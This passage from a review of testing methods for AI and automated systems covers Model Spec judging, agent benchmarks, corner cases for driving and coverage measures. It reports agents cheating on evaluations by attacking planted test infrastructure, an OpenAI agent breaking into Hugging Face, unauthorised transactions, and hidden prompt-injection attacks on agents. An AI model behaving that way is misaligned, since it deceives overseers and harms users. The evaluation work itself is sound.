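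The results also depend heavily on how many judges must object for an answer to count as a violation. The 9.7% figure requires at least two of the three judges to object. If one objection is enough, it rises to 49.4%. Pairs of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of answers, and many of their disagreements show what the rules leave unclear. For example, one user wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 approved of an answer that provided one because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the same answer inaccurate because it omitted two established theories. The Model Spec would have to state whether an omission can count as an inaccuracy before anyone could test for this kind of violation.

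Traceability is also weak here. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that developers update models and specifications on separate schedules, and outsiders don't know which version of the specification a company used to train a given model. A failed test may therefore mean only that the model learned an older version. OpenAI now provides its own prompts and procedure for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec, but a company could remove the uncertainty about versions simply by publishing the specification's version number with each model.

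### Turning engineering requirements into tests for agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, usually with software tools. If the agent produces something that runs, the tester can measure the result instead of asking a grader for an opinion. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 101 tasks in Simulink, a program engineers use to simulate machines and control systems as diagrams of connected blocks. The agent gets a written specification, such as one for an aircraft with tilting rotors, and has to deliver a working simulation.

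For each task, experts first ran a reference system and recorded its inputs, outputs, operating range and behaviour over time. They used this record to write the specification, and then turned the requirements into four families of tests. Here is how the families might apply to a cooling system for a battery:

| Family | What it tests | Possible test for the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | normal and boundary conditions, changing loads, disturbances | full load on the hottest permitted day |
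| Interaction and fault | several conditions at once, and faults | the pump fails during fast charging |
| Temporal process | start-up, order of events, recovery | the temperature returns to normal soon after the pump restarts |
| Mechanism and cause | whether the result comes about in the required way | the cooling weakens when the tester blocks the coolant |

The last family of tests would catch an agent whose block simply replays a plausible temperature curve. Every test specifies the conditions, the signals to record, the quantities to calculate and how to interpret them. The agents never saw the test conditions or thresholds, so they couldn't tune their simulations to pass.

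The scoring also addresses the problem with the medical rubrics. A simulation that is missing, doesn't run, or lacks a required function or connection gets zero. The others get marks for up to six qualities, such as accuracy and recovery from disturbances. The evaluator raises each mark to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results. If five equally weighted qualities score 90 and the sixth scores 10, the ordinary average is 77, but this method gives 62. If the sixth scores zero, the whole simulation scores zero.

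Claude Opus 4.8, running in the Claude Code software, scored highest, with 42.86 out of 100 across three runs of each task. It delivered a simulation in 95% of runs. The simulation ran in 86% of runs and had the required functions and connections in 77%. The experts' reference systems averaged 96.01, so the tests were possible to pass. Newer models have come out since, but the drop from 95% to 77% shows that checking only whether the agent delivered a file would be misleading.

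The tests also avoid the common shortcut of comparing the agent's work with the reference system. Experts sorted 95 of Claude's simulations by how closely their structure resembled the reference. Seven of the 39 closest matches scored zero, while half of the best-scoring quarter differed from the reference in at least some important ways.

Two experts independently rated 30 simulations, and their ratings agreed closely with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement) and with the automatic scores. The experts agreed far more than the physicians did on HealthBench, though 12 of the 30 simulations had scored zero and were probably easy to judge. The physicians also had to decide whether a paragraph of advice was good enough, which leaves more room for disagreement than an engineer reading a temperature off a graph.

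Even so, the tests could check only written requirements. The top agent produced 31 simulations that scored at least 70, but the SimuVerity team's experts called the layout of eight of them severely disordered. The specification did not prescribe a layout, so these diagrams lost no marks, although another engineer would struggle to maintain them.

### How the agent reached the result

An agent can also get the right result in an unacceptable way, for example by stealing the answer key. Singapore AISI therefore recommends testing both the outcome and the steps that led to it, including whether the agent did what it claims to have done.

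OpenAI built one such test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. It took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, in which the agent has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden code. It planted a second code in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the agent was not supposed to attack. The problems had to be nearly impossible because an agent that can solve a task honestly has little reason to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted code in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI cautions that this is limited evidence about other tasks, since the test used only two planted targets. It also lists the models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment results.

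Another set of tests had agents work in email, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task could be completed safely, so an agent could not fail because the task was impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. The rate fell to 7.4% when the model also received the policy that users get by default, which states when to ask for approval. Both results came from the same model, so testers who want to know what users will experience have to test it with the instructions, tools and filters that users will have.

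In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of such behaviour. Across 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which an agent cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If every scenario counts equally, a rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24.

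### Why one passed run is weak evidence

Because language models usually pick their words at random, a single pass may just be luck. If every run has the same chance of cheating, Gray Swan's rates imply the following:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance that one run shows none | Chance that ten runs show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 96% | 66% |
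| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 92% | 43% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 49% | less than 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 37% | less than 0.1% |

A tester who runs each model once has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no cheating, even from Gemini 3.8 Flash. With ten runs per model, the tester will almost certainly catch the two worst models cheating, but will still miss Claude Fable 5.2's cheating two times in three. Putting a reliable upper limit on a low cheating rate takes many more runs.

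Repeated testing matters even for elementary tasks. Kelly and colleagues built the 544 elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on single tries, but their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right on every repeated try and close variant.

This drop shows that models answer many questions correctly on one try but wrongly on another, which the single-try scores could not show. If each model had always failed the same 3% of questions and passed the rest, its score would have stayed at 97%. Some of the errors come from randomness and some from changes in the wording, and a developer would deal with them differently. Repeating the identical question isolates the effect of randomness, while CheckList's invariance tests can help find errors caused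 by wording. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable next word every time, so they could not see the effect of randomness.

How to score repeated runs of a test depends on how the agent will be used. A programmer who can check an agent's work and discard bad attempts needs only one success in several tries, while someone defending an agent against attackers needs it to resist every time. In tests by Gray Swan that OpenAI reports, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, such as web pages. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 27.0%.

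The parent with the feverish baby will probably ask only once and can't recognise a bad answer, so the requirement should specify how many times to test the model as well as what its answer must say. For example, the tester could write 20 versions of the parent's message, with different wording, spelling and amounts of detail, and run each one ten times. The model would fail if any of the 200 answers didn't tell the parent to take the baby to a doctor.

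## How are corner cases defined and found?

A tester has to think of the feverish baby before writing 20 versions of a parent's message. Learned models also fail in situations that no tester thought of, so researchers have tried to classify such corner cases and find them systematically. Most of this work concerns automated cars, especially their cameras.

### A classification for cameras

In 2020, Jasmin Breitenstein and colleagues proposed a classification of corner cases with five levels, ordered by how difficult each should be to detect. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, added a list of examples. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extended the classification to radar and lidar (which measures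 distance with laser light), grouped the levels into layers, and added a layer for faults in the model.

| Layer | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pixel | The camera has dead pixels after a fall. |
| Content | Domain | A car from continental Europe drives in Britain, where traffic keeps left. |
| Content | Object | A bear stands in a residential street. |
| Content | Scene | A storm has blown a tree onto the road. |
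| Temporal | Scenario | A person steps onto the road from behind a parked construction trailer. |
| Method | The model itself | The network misses a pedestrian who is in plain view. |

The scene level covers familiar objects in unusual places or numbers, such as people at a street demonstration. The scenario level includes potentially dangerous situations, even everyday ones such as overtaking a cyclist, which could end in a collision. It also includes situations missing from the training data. Joining a motorway would count on that basis, although it adds no particular danger.

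### Rare in the world or hard for the model

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann object in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) that such lists reflect what people find difficult. For example, the 2021 list includes a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, yet BMW's and Daimler's Level 3 systems, which drive without constant supervision, operate only in traffic jams.

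They propose a definition that depends on the training data instead. A new image x with correct label y is a corner case if:

P(x, y) ≈ 0

P describes how common such pairs are in the training data. Schmidt and colleagues use Cityscapes, a collection of street images without bad weather or aeroplanes, as an example. For a model trained on it, a foggy street is a "co-variate" corner case, because the whole image looks different but the objects are familiar. An aeroplane on the road is a "semantic" corner case, because an unknown object appears in an otherwise familiar image. If developers add enough foggy images to the training data, fog stops being a corner case.

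Developers can use this definition to decide what data to collect. But a gap in the data is only a reason to expect failure. A model may work correctly on its first foggy street, yet fail on a street where every object is ordinary. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, show failures with ordinary objects in simulated images of a car and a pedestrian. When the car and the pedestrian's trousers were blue, the network detected both the car and the pedestrian. When the car and trousers were white, it missed the car. With a different model of white car, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian.

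Experts can list situations that are rare in the world, such as bears and fallen trees, but they cannot reliably identify which situations are hard for a particular model. An expert would not think to list white trousers next to one type of white car, because a person has no trouble seeing either. Testers have to run the model to find such cases.

Experts are still needed to decide which errors matter. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, weight each wrongly labelled pixel by its importance for safety. In one illustration, the overlap between an object's predicted and true outlines scores 0.47 out of 1 without weighting. If the object is a person, the weighted score is 0.46 when they are far away and 0.37 when they are close to the car.

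### Asking experts and searching recordings

Breitenstein and colleagues described the examples in their 2021 list as scenes, so that a team could record them. *A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline* (Tülleners, 2023) converts experts' descriptions into an ontology, a formal list of objects and their relations that a program can use to look for corner cases.

According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), experts have to revise hand-written scenario collections as sensors and driving functions improve, and can't easily adapt them to a specific vehicle. The paper's method turns written records of past failures into simulated scenarios.

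Language models can write new scenarios much faster than experts, but they have a similar limitation. *SPHINX* (2026) warns that a language model may describe plausible traffic without knowing the weaknesses of the driving system under test, and argues that scenarios should start from evidence of how that system fails. *VILTA* (2026) argues that the usual method, in which a language model describes a scenario and a separate program builds it, is inefficient.

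Recorded driving contains situations that nobody had to imagine, but there is far too much of it for people to watch. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that picks out surprising moments. It defines a corner case as "a non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location", and each part of the definition has its own step:

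1. One network predicts the next video frame from the earlier ones, and the program measures how far the prediction differs from the real frame.
2. Another network identifies the relevant objects, such as pedestrians.
3. The program flags the frame if a large prediction error coincides with a relevant object in a relevant place.

A pedestrian walking steadily along the pavement should produce a small error, and one who darts out from behind a van should produce a large one. Bolte and colleagues had only preliminary results, which they judged by eye because they lacked recordings with labelled corner cases.

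Other programs compress an image and rebuild it, on the assumption that unusual images will come out worse. Some look for images on which the model has low confidence. A tester can also run two models on the same recording and keep the moments where they disagree, since at least one must be wrong. This needs no labels, but it misses every error that both models make. Confidence scores also miss errors, because a model can be confidently wrong.

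Cases taken from recordings are realistic, but Waymo found that recordings contain few dangerous situations, so testers who want near-crashes usually use a simulator.

### Turning a requirement into a number

A simulator can run millions of scenarios, but if failures are rare, choosing scenarios at random wastes most of the runs. An optimiser is a program that adjusts the conditions after each run to get closer to a failure, so it needs a measure of how close each run came, not just a pass or fail. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, provides this measure as a number.

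Take the requirement "the gap shall always exceed 5 metres". In STL it reads:

□(g > 5)

The square means "always", and g is the gap to the car ahead in metres. The score for a run, which researchers call its robustness, is:

robustness = smallest value of (g − 5) during the run

A positive score means the run met the requirement, and a negative score means it broke it. Suppose the car ahead brakes and the optimiser can choose how hard. The simulator might record these gaps, one per second:

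| Run | Braking of the car ahead | Gaps (metres) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m/s² | 20, 17, 15, 14, 16 | +9 |
| 2 | 4 m/s² | 20, 15, 11, 9, 12 | +4 |
| 3 | 3 m/s² | 20, 16, 13, 11, 14 | +6 |
| 4 | 6 m/s² | 20, 13, 7, 4, 6 | −1 |

The first three runs pass, so the optimiser can't use their verdicts to choose the next run. The scores show that run 2 came closer to failure than run 1, and that run 3 moved away from it. The optimiser therefore tries harder braking and finds a failure in run 4. Researchers call this falsification. A person could do this by hand if only one condition varied, but a real search may vary a dozen at once.

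More complicated requirements also produce a single number. "Always" takes the smallest score over time and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For example, a more lenient requirement might be that whenever the gap is 5 metres or less, it shall exceed 5 metres again within 2 seconds. Run 4 meets this with a score of +1, because the gap recovers from 4 metres to 6 in one second, so the optimiser would have to keep searching for a violation.

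A search that finds no failure doesn't prove the system is safe. Tuncali and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide in general whether every possible run meets such a requirement. Low positive scores are still useful because they identify near-failures worth examining.

### An early search with a learned component

Tuncali and colleagues applied this method to a complete simulated car, in which a neural network detected objects in the camera images. In their first scenario, a pedestrian steps out in front of a parked car. They varied the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the type and colour of the parked car, and the colours of the pedestrian's clothes.

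They began with 195 planned tests, chosen to include many different combinations of these conditions. The car collided in 67 of them. An optimiser then started from passing tests with low scores and found five more collisions in up to 300 further simulations. It used simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result so that it doesn't get stuck.

The planned tests took 2 hours 10 minutes and found a collision every 2 minutes on average. The search took 3 hours 33 minutes and found one every 43 minutes. The comparison favours the planned tests, because the search started from cases the car had already passed, but it suggests that a tester should try a systematic set of combinations first and turn to an optimiser once the easy failures have been found.

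Some of the 67 collisions may have been impossible to avoid. The timing left the car 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian was directly in front of it, which is 42 metres at the top speed of 30 m/s. A car braking at 7.6 m/s², like the reference driver in Regulation 157, needs 59 metres to stop from that speed, so it would have to start braking before the pedestrian was in its path.

Tuncali and colleagues recognise that if the requirement is simply to avoid collisions, an optimiser that controls the other road users can aim them at the car. They also used a narrower requirement, under which a collision counts only if a sensor had missed or misplaced a visible object shortly before. The planned tests produced 67 failures of this requirement too. Every such failure includes a collision, so these must be the same 67 runs, with a detection error before each crash. This makes the crashes more informative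 for developers, although the detection error may not have caused them.

Two other searches started without planned tests. In one, the automated car turned left while an oncoming car ran a red light. After 58 simulations, the optimiser found a crash in which the system had misjudged the other car's position and braked too late. The other search was for uncomfortable braking. After 232 simulations, it found a case in which the car released its brakes three times within 0.4 seconds, a fault that a tester looking only for collisions would have missed.

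### Looking for the most likely failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely failure. An optimiser that searches only for the lowest score may find a crash that depends on a very unlikely series of coincidences. Lee demonstrated the method on a prototype system that prevents mid-air collisions between aircraft.

At each step of the simulation, a program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in another aircraft's path. It uses reinforcement learning, trying many sequences of disturbances and receiving the highest reward for those that end in failure and consist of likely disturbances. Suppose one crash requires a single event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another requires three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The second crash has a probability of 1 in 8,000, so the first should earn a higher reward. The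 program needs no information about the internal workings of the tested system.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to cars. A version with a neural network found more probable failures than an older search technique, and found them more efficiently. But in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the method tends to produce unavoidable crashes and repeat the same types of failure. They found a wider range of failures by building driving knowledge into the search. The method has since spread to other vehicles, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it for maritime systems.

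Human judgment can also guide the search. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) tested a driving model on a simulated three-lane motorway with 40 vehicles. The search controlled the eight nearest vehicles, each of which could change lanes, accelerate, brake or carry on. Assigning a realistic probability to every combination of these actions was impractical, so the search looked for dangerous driving instead of likely failures.

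People labelled moments from sample runs as dangerous or safe, and a network was trained to predict their labels. The search was then rewarded for finding crashes that came after many dangerous moments. In one setup, the median share of unsafe moments in the crash runs was 32%, compared with 21% for a search guided only by the distance to the car ahead. Unsafe moments were identified using a separate set of mathematical safety rules, so the gain doesn't just reflect the labellers' opinions.

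Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried using the driving model's estimates of which moments were critical, but this made little difference. These estimates rate a moment as critical when the best action is much better than the others. When a car has vehicles on both sides, staying in its lane is far better than swerving, so the moment is rated critical even if the situation is safe. Just before an unavoidable crash, every action is equally bad, so the moment isn't rated critical.

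This comparison of two ways to guide a search doesn't show whether search programs find better cases than experts write. The results of Tuncali and colleagues don't show this either, because their engineers chose the situations and the optimiser found only the values. Researchers could test this directly by giving experts and a search program the same driving system and the same number of simulations, then counting the distinct, avoidable failures each found.

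Adaptive methods can also help when a tester already has more scenarios than they can run. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) found that methods that used earlier results to choose the next test achieved between 66% and 86% of the best possible result when limited to 50 tests. The choice of method mattered much less when the limit was almost high enough to run every scenario. The paper also cautions that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied, serious or representative ones.

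### Failures that would never happen

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) identifies the central difficulty for all these searches as finding scenarios that expose failures but could really happen. *ScenePilot* (2026) addresses part of this by estimating, for each scenario, whether a crash is physically avoidable and how likely the driving system is to fail. The search aims for scenarios where a safe response exists but the system doesn't find it. If another vehicle's behaviour is about to make a crash unavoidable, the program steers the scenario back towards one where the car can avoid a crash.

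ScenePilot produced more dangerous scenarios than the methods it was compared with, while keeping impossible ones rare. Further training on these scenarios also reduced crashes. But an avoidable crash may still be extremely unlikely. For example, it is physically possible for a driver to swerve across three lanes at the exact moment the automated car fails to see them. Adaptive stress testing accounts for likelihood, but its results depend on the accuracy of the probabilities the tester provides. A careful tester would check both feasibility and likelihood, and could also run a reference driver through each scenario.

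The simulator may also be wrong. Tuncali and colleagues argue that advanced graphics can minimise the difference between simulated and real tests, but they don't measure that difference. The robustness score helps because it shows the size of each failure. If distances in the simulator can be off by 2 metres, a score of −1 doesn't establish that the real car would have failed. The tester can repeat the most important failures on a track, as Waymo did with some of its scenarios.

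Generative world models are a newer alternative to hand-built simulators. They are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what will happen next, often as video, including how the scene responds to the tested system's actions. They can reproduce details that nobody programmed, such as the spray behind a lorry. Researchers have begun to use them for testing. For example, *Where World Models Break* (2026) cites dWorldEval, a 2026 method for evaluating robot control systems inside a world model.

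A world model is learned from data, and it is likely to be least accurate in situations that are rare in that data. A search for corner cases targets those same situations, so an optimiser could find a "crash" in which a pedestrian appears from nowhere because the world model made a mistake. *Where World Models Break* is about finding failures in the world models themselves, which testers need to do before they can trust such crashes.

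Even a realistic failure may occur in only one system. Lee describes a version of adaptive stress testing that compares two systems and looks for failures that occur in one but not the other, which is useful for checking whether a new release has introduced a fault. A list of one model's failures is a poor test of another model, which may handle all of them and fail elsewhere. Developers who retrain a detector on white cars and white trousers should keep the original images in case the fault comes back, and should run the whole search again because the new model may have trouble with a different colour.

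## When have the tests covered the conditions of use?

Testers who find no corner cases may only have looked in the wrong places, so the search alone cannot tell them when to stop. They therefore also measure coverage, the share of some countable set that their tests have reached. For ordinary code they count lines and decisions, but those counts are useless for a neural network, so they have to count something else.

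Requirements are the easiest thing to count. The traceability record shows which requirements have tests, and in its 2024 concept paper EASA recommends an analysis to confirm that test cases cover all of them. But a single test is enough to mark a requirement as covered. SMIRK was required to identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, and the tests for that requirement included only three people. A tester also needs to know how many different situations the tests for each requirement include.

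### Counting neurons

A neuron in an artificial network computes one number from its inputs, and testers call the neuron activated when that number exceeds a chosen threshold. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed a measure based on this in *DeepXplore*, as a replacement for code coverage:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates ÷ all neurons

In the networks DeepXplore examined, ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code but strongly activated at most 34% of the neurons, so further tests could still raise the share of neurons activated. DeepXplore also used this measure to generate tests. Its program took several networks trained for the same task and altered an image until the networks disagreed, while trying to activate neurons that earlier tests had missed. It found thousands of errors, including cases where a driving model would have steered into a guard rail.

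Neuron coverage is easy to satisfy because it doesn't measure which neurons activate together. In a network of 1,000 neurons, two images reach 100% coverage if the first activates 500 neurons and the second activates the other 500. But the neurons can be on or off in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and the two images produce only two of them. A tester can also raise the score without adding tests by lowering the threshold at which a neuron counts as activated.

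Later studies questioned whether coverage had helped to find the errors. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that images altered to fool a network are spread throughout the regions that coverage measures define, while natural images are sparse there. They concluded that the earlier tools probably found errors because they were searching for such altered images, and that the high coverage was incidental.

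In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether increasing neuron coverage produces better test sets. They took existing programs that alter images to fool a network and added a reward for activating more neurons. Higher coverage went with fewer defects found, less natural images, and wrong answers concentrated in a few classes.

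These results give little reason to stop testing because neuron coverage is high, or to continue because it is low. Activations may still help a tester choose varied inputs, as Sahu and Carlan used them to do for stop signs. EASA's 2024 checks for deciding when to finish testing a trained model cover requirements, operating conditions and stability, and do not mention neurons.

### Counting pairs of conditions

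Counting the operating conditions themselves is better, because requirements refer to them and a person can understand what is missing. But the number of combinations grows quickly, as it did for the car cutting in on a motorway. Ten conditions with four values each make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

Pairwise testing reduces this by requiring only that every value of each condition appears with every value of each other condition in at least one test. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. Each test sets all ten conditions, so it covers 45 of these combinations. At least 16 tests are therefore necessary, and in practice a few tens are enough.

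The method is easiest to follow with three conditions of two values each, here for the airport sign reader:

| Test | Weather | Light | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | afternoon | on the centre line |
| 2 | clear | dusk | off to one side |
| 3 | fog | afternoon | off to one side |
| 4 | fog | dusk | on the centre line |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values, so four tests cover all 12 pairs. But none of the tests combines fog, dusk and an off-centre camera, which is the kind of corner case the sign reader might well fail on.

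Pairwise testing therefore assumes that one or two conditions are enough to trigger a failure, whatever values the others have. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found evidence for this when they compared failure reports from several kinds of ordinary software. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 97% of the failures in medical devices and 76% of those in a web browser, and no failure needed more than six. This makes sense for code that people write, since a typical "if" statement mentions only a few conditions.

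A neural network has no "if" statements, and every part of an image can influence the network's output. The failures that Tuncali and colleagues found with white cars seem to have depended on the car's model, the car's colour and the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. If a failure needs three particular values out of the ten conditions, a random test has a 1 in 64 chance of containing them, and 30 random tests have about a 38% chance of including them at least once. Testers can cover every triple of values instead, but there are 7,680 triples, and covering them takes at least 64 tests.

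Learned models also need more than one test per pair, because their requirements usually set a success rate. Measuring that rate on 100 images for every pair of values would take at least 1,600 images, even if they were perfectly balanced. That is a modest number if the tester can make the images to order, but recordings seldom contain enough images of two rare conditions together.

### Dividing the operating domain into regions

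Testers can measure coverage of continuous conditions, such as distance and speed, by plotting each test as a point in a space with one dimension per condition and estimating how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the points fill. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in measures of this kind. If a tester draws a boundary around all the points, a large untested region in the middle still counts as covered. If the tester draws a sphere around each point and adds up the volumes, overlapping spheres can push coverage above 100%.

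Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead divide each condition into intervals, called bins, and count the combinations of bins. A combination is covered when at least one recorded moment falls inside it, and they consider coverage sufficient only at 100%.

They tried this on VerticalCAS, a neural-network prototype from the same family as the next generation of airliner collision-avoidance systems. It advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close. The system has five inputs:

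| Input | Range | Bins at first | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| The aircraft's own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| The intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time until the two are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| The previous advice | nine options | 9 | 1 |
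| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

Nearly all of the reduction comes from two decisions. The intruder flew level in every scenario, so its vertical speed needed only one bin. The team also gave the previous advice one bin, reasoning that it stops the advice from flipping back and forth and doesn't describe where the aircraft are.

Two further rules remove combinations that cannot lead to a near collision, which here means passing within 100 feet vertically. The first rule sets a maximum relevant altitude difference, given the time left. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute covers at most 53.3 feet per second, so a near collision τ seconds from now is possible only if the altitude difference is at most:

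h_max = 100 + 53.3τ feet, up to the limit of 1,500

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. Beyond about 26 seconds, the rule removes nothing. The second rule drops every combination in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the intruder is above and the aircraft is descending. It removes half of the 192,000 combinations, and the altitude rule removes about a fifth of the rest, leaving 76,416.

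Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. These rows fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations. They covered 2,001, or 2.62%, of the 76,416 combinations that remained after the two rules were applied.

The data has a huge number of rows but covers few combinations because each simulated flight supplies a long series of nearly identical moments. The flights also resembled each other, since they started about 55 seconds before the closest point and the aircraft began its avoidance manoeuvre about 30 seconds before it. The earlier experiments had other purposes, so the low coverage is no criticism of them. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is useful because a program can convert it into new scenarios. One flight passes through many combinations, so covering them all should take far fewer than 74,415 flights.

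The percentage depends on the size of the bins, which for altitude is 30 feet. Doubling the bin width for all three remaining inputs would have cut the number of combinations from 192,000 to 24,000, and the same recordings would have covered a larger share of them. Stefani and colleagues recommend smaller bins where a condition matters more for safety, but they used equal bins throughout this demonstration. Teams should set the bin sizes before they look at the coverage, for the same reason that they should set a requirement before they see the test results.

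### Whether the reduction lost anything important

Stefani and colleagues claim that their reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations. This holds for the altitude rule if the intruder always flies level, but their table of inputs allows it to climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. If one aircraft climbs while the other descends, they can close at twice the speed, and the limit with 10 seconds left rises from 633 feet to 1,167. Stefani and colleagues mention this case and explain that the formula should then add the two vertical speeds.

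The rule about moving apart has the same problem. Suppose the intruder is 500 feet above the aircraft and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the aircraft descends at 500 feet per minute. The vertical gap shrinks by 2,500 feet per minute, so the two reach the same altitude in 12 seconds. The rule removes this case as harmless because it checks only whether the aircraft is below the intruder and descending.

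Fixing the intruder's vertical speed is therefore legitimate only if the ODD is limited to level intruders. The team's second paper on these systems does set that speed to zero in the ODD. The analysis is then consistent, but the coverage figure cannot support using the system where other aircraft climb and descend, as they do around every airport.

Merging the nine previous advisories is harder to defend, because the previous advisory is one of the system's inputs, and the right advice in a given position may depend on whether the pilot has just heard "climb" or "descend". After the merger, one flight with one previous advisory marks the combination as covered for all nine. If the network wrongly reverses its advice only after a "descend", the tester may never see the fault, even though the system uses the previous advisory to prevent such reversals.

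The rule about moving apart can also remove dangerous cases when the intruder does fly level. For example, an aircraft that is 300 feet above the intruder and climbing, with 20 seconds left, is safe if it continues to climb. But a faulty network might tell it to descend, and it has enough time to come down into the intruder's path. The altitude rule allows for this, since it considers the fastest climb or descent the aircraft could make. The rule about moving apart assumes the aircraft will carry on as it is, although the system under test exists to change what the aircraft does.

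The two rules exclude 4,454 (69%) of the 6,455 combinations in the recordings, probably because the aircraft spend much of each flight moving apart after a successful manoeuvre. Those moments would show whether the network sticks to good advice once it has given it.

The task would still be possible with these cases included. With a level intruder, the altitude rule alone leaves 152,832 combinations, and counting the nine advisories separately raises this to about 1.4 million. A computer can easily run a small network on that many inputs, but simulating complete encounters takes longer, and someone still has to specify the right advice for each.

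A camera system has far more combinations of conditions to test. Twenty conditions with four values each make about 1.1 trillion combinations. Stefani and colleagues suggest first merging related conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and checking that the merger hides no dangerous differences. Heavy snow and heavy rain, for example, can look very different to a camera. Their method also needs conditions whose values have an order, so it converts time of day to brightness. It does not yet handle unordered categories, such as whether the object ahead is a cyclist or a horse. They did not need to merge any conditions for VerticalCAS, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

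Tests that cover every listed condition can still miss conditions of use if the list is incomplete. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts usually write the operational design domain (ODD) early in development and often leave it incomplete, especially in how conditions depend on each other. They propose building the ODD from recorded data, so that a new situation belongs to it if it is close enough to recorded ones. This captures dependencies that an expert might miss, such as how visibility changes with the weather. But it leaves out any conditions missing from the recordings, so an expert still has to check for gaps.

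### Whether the test data have the right proportions

Test data are complete if they include every relevant combination of conditions, and representative if those combinations appear in the proportions expected in use. Data can have either property without the other. For example, a test set with 100 images of every combination of weather and light is complete, but foggy evenings make up a far larger share of it than they do at a real airport.

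In the companion paper *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) look for a way to measure representativeness. The tester first needs a target distribution for each condition. Ideally this comes from records of real operations. If those are unavailable, it comes from simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgment, in that order of preference.

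The traditional way to compare data with a target is the chi-squared test, which EASA names as one option. The tester sorts the data into bins, compares the number observed in each bin (O) with the number expected (E), and adds up:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² ÷ E

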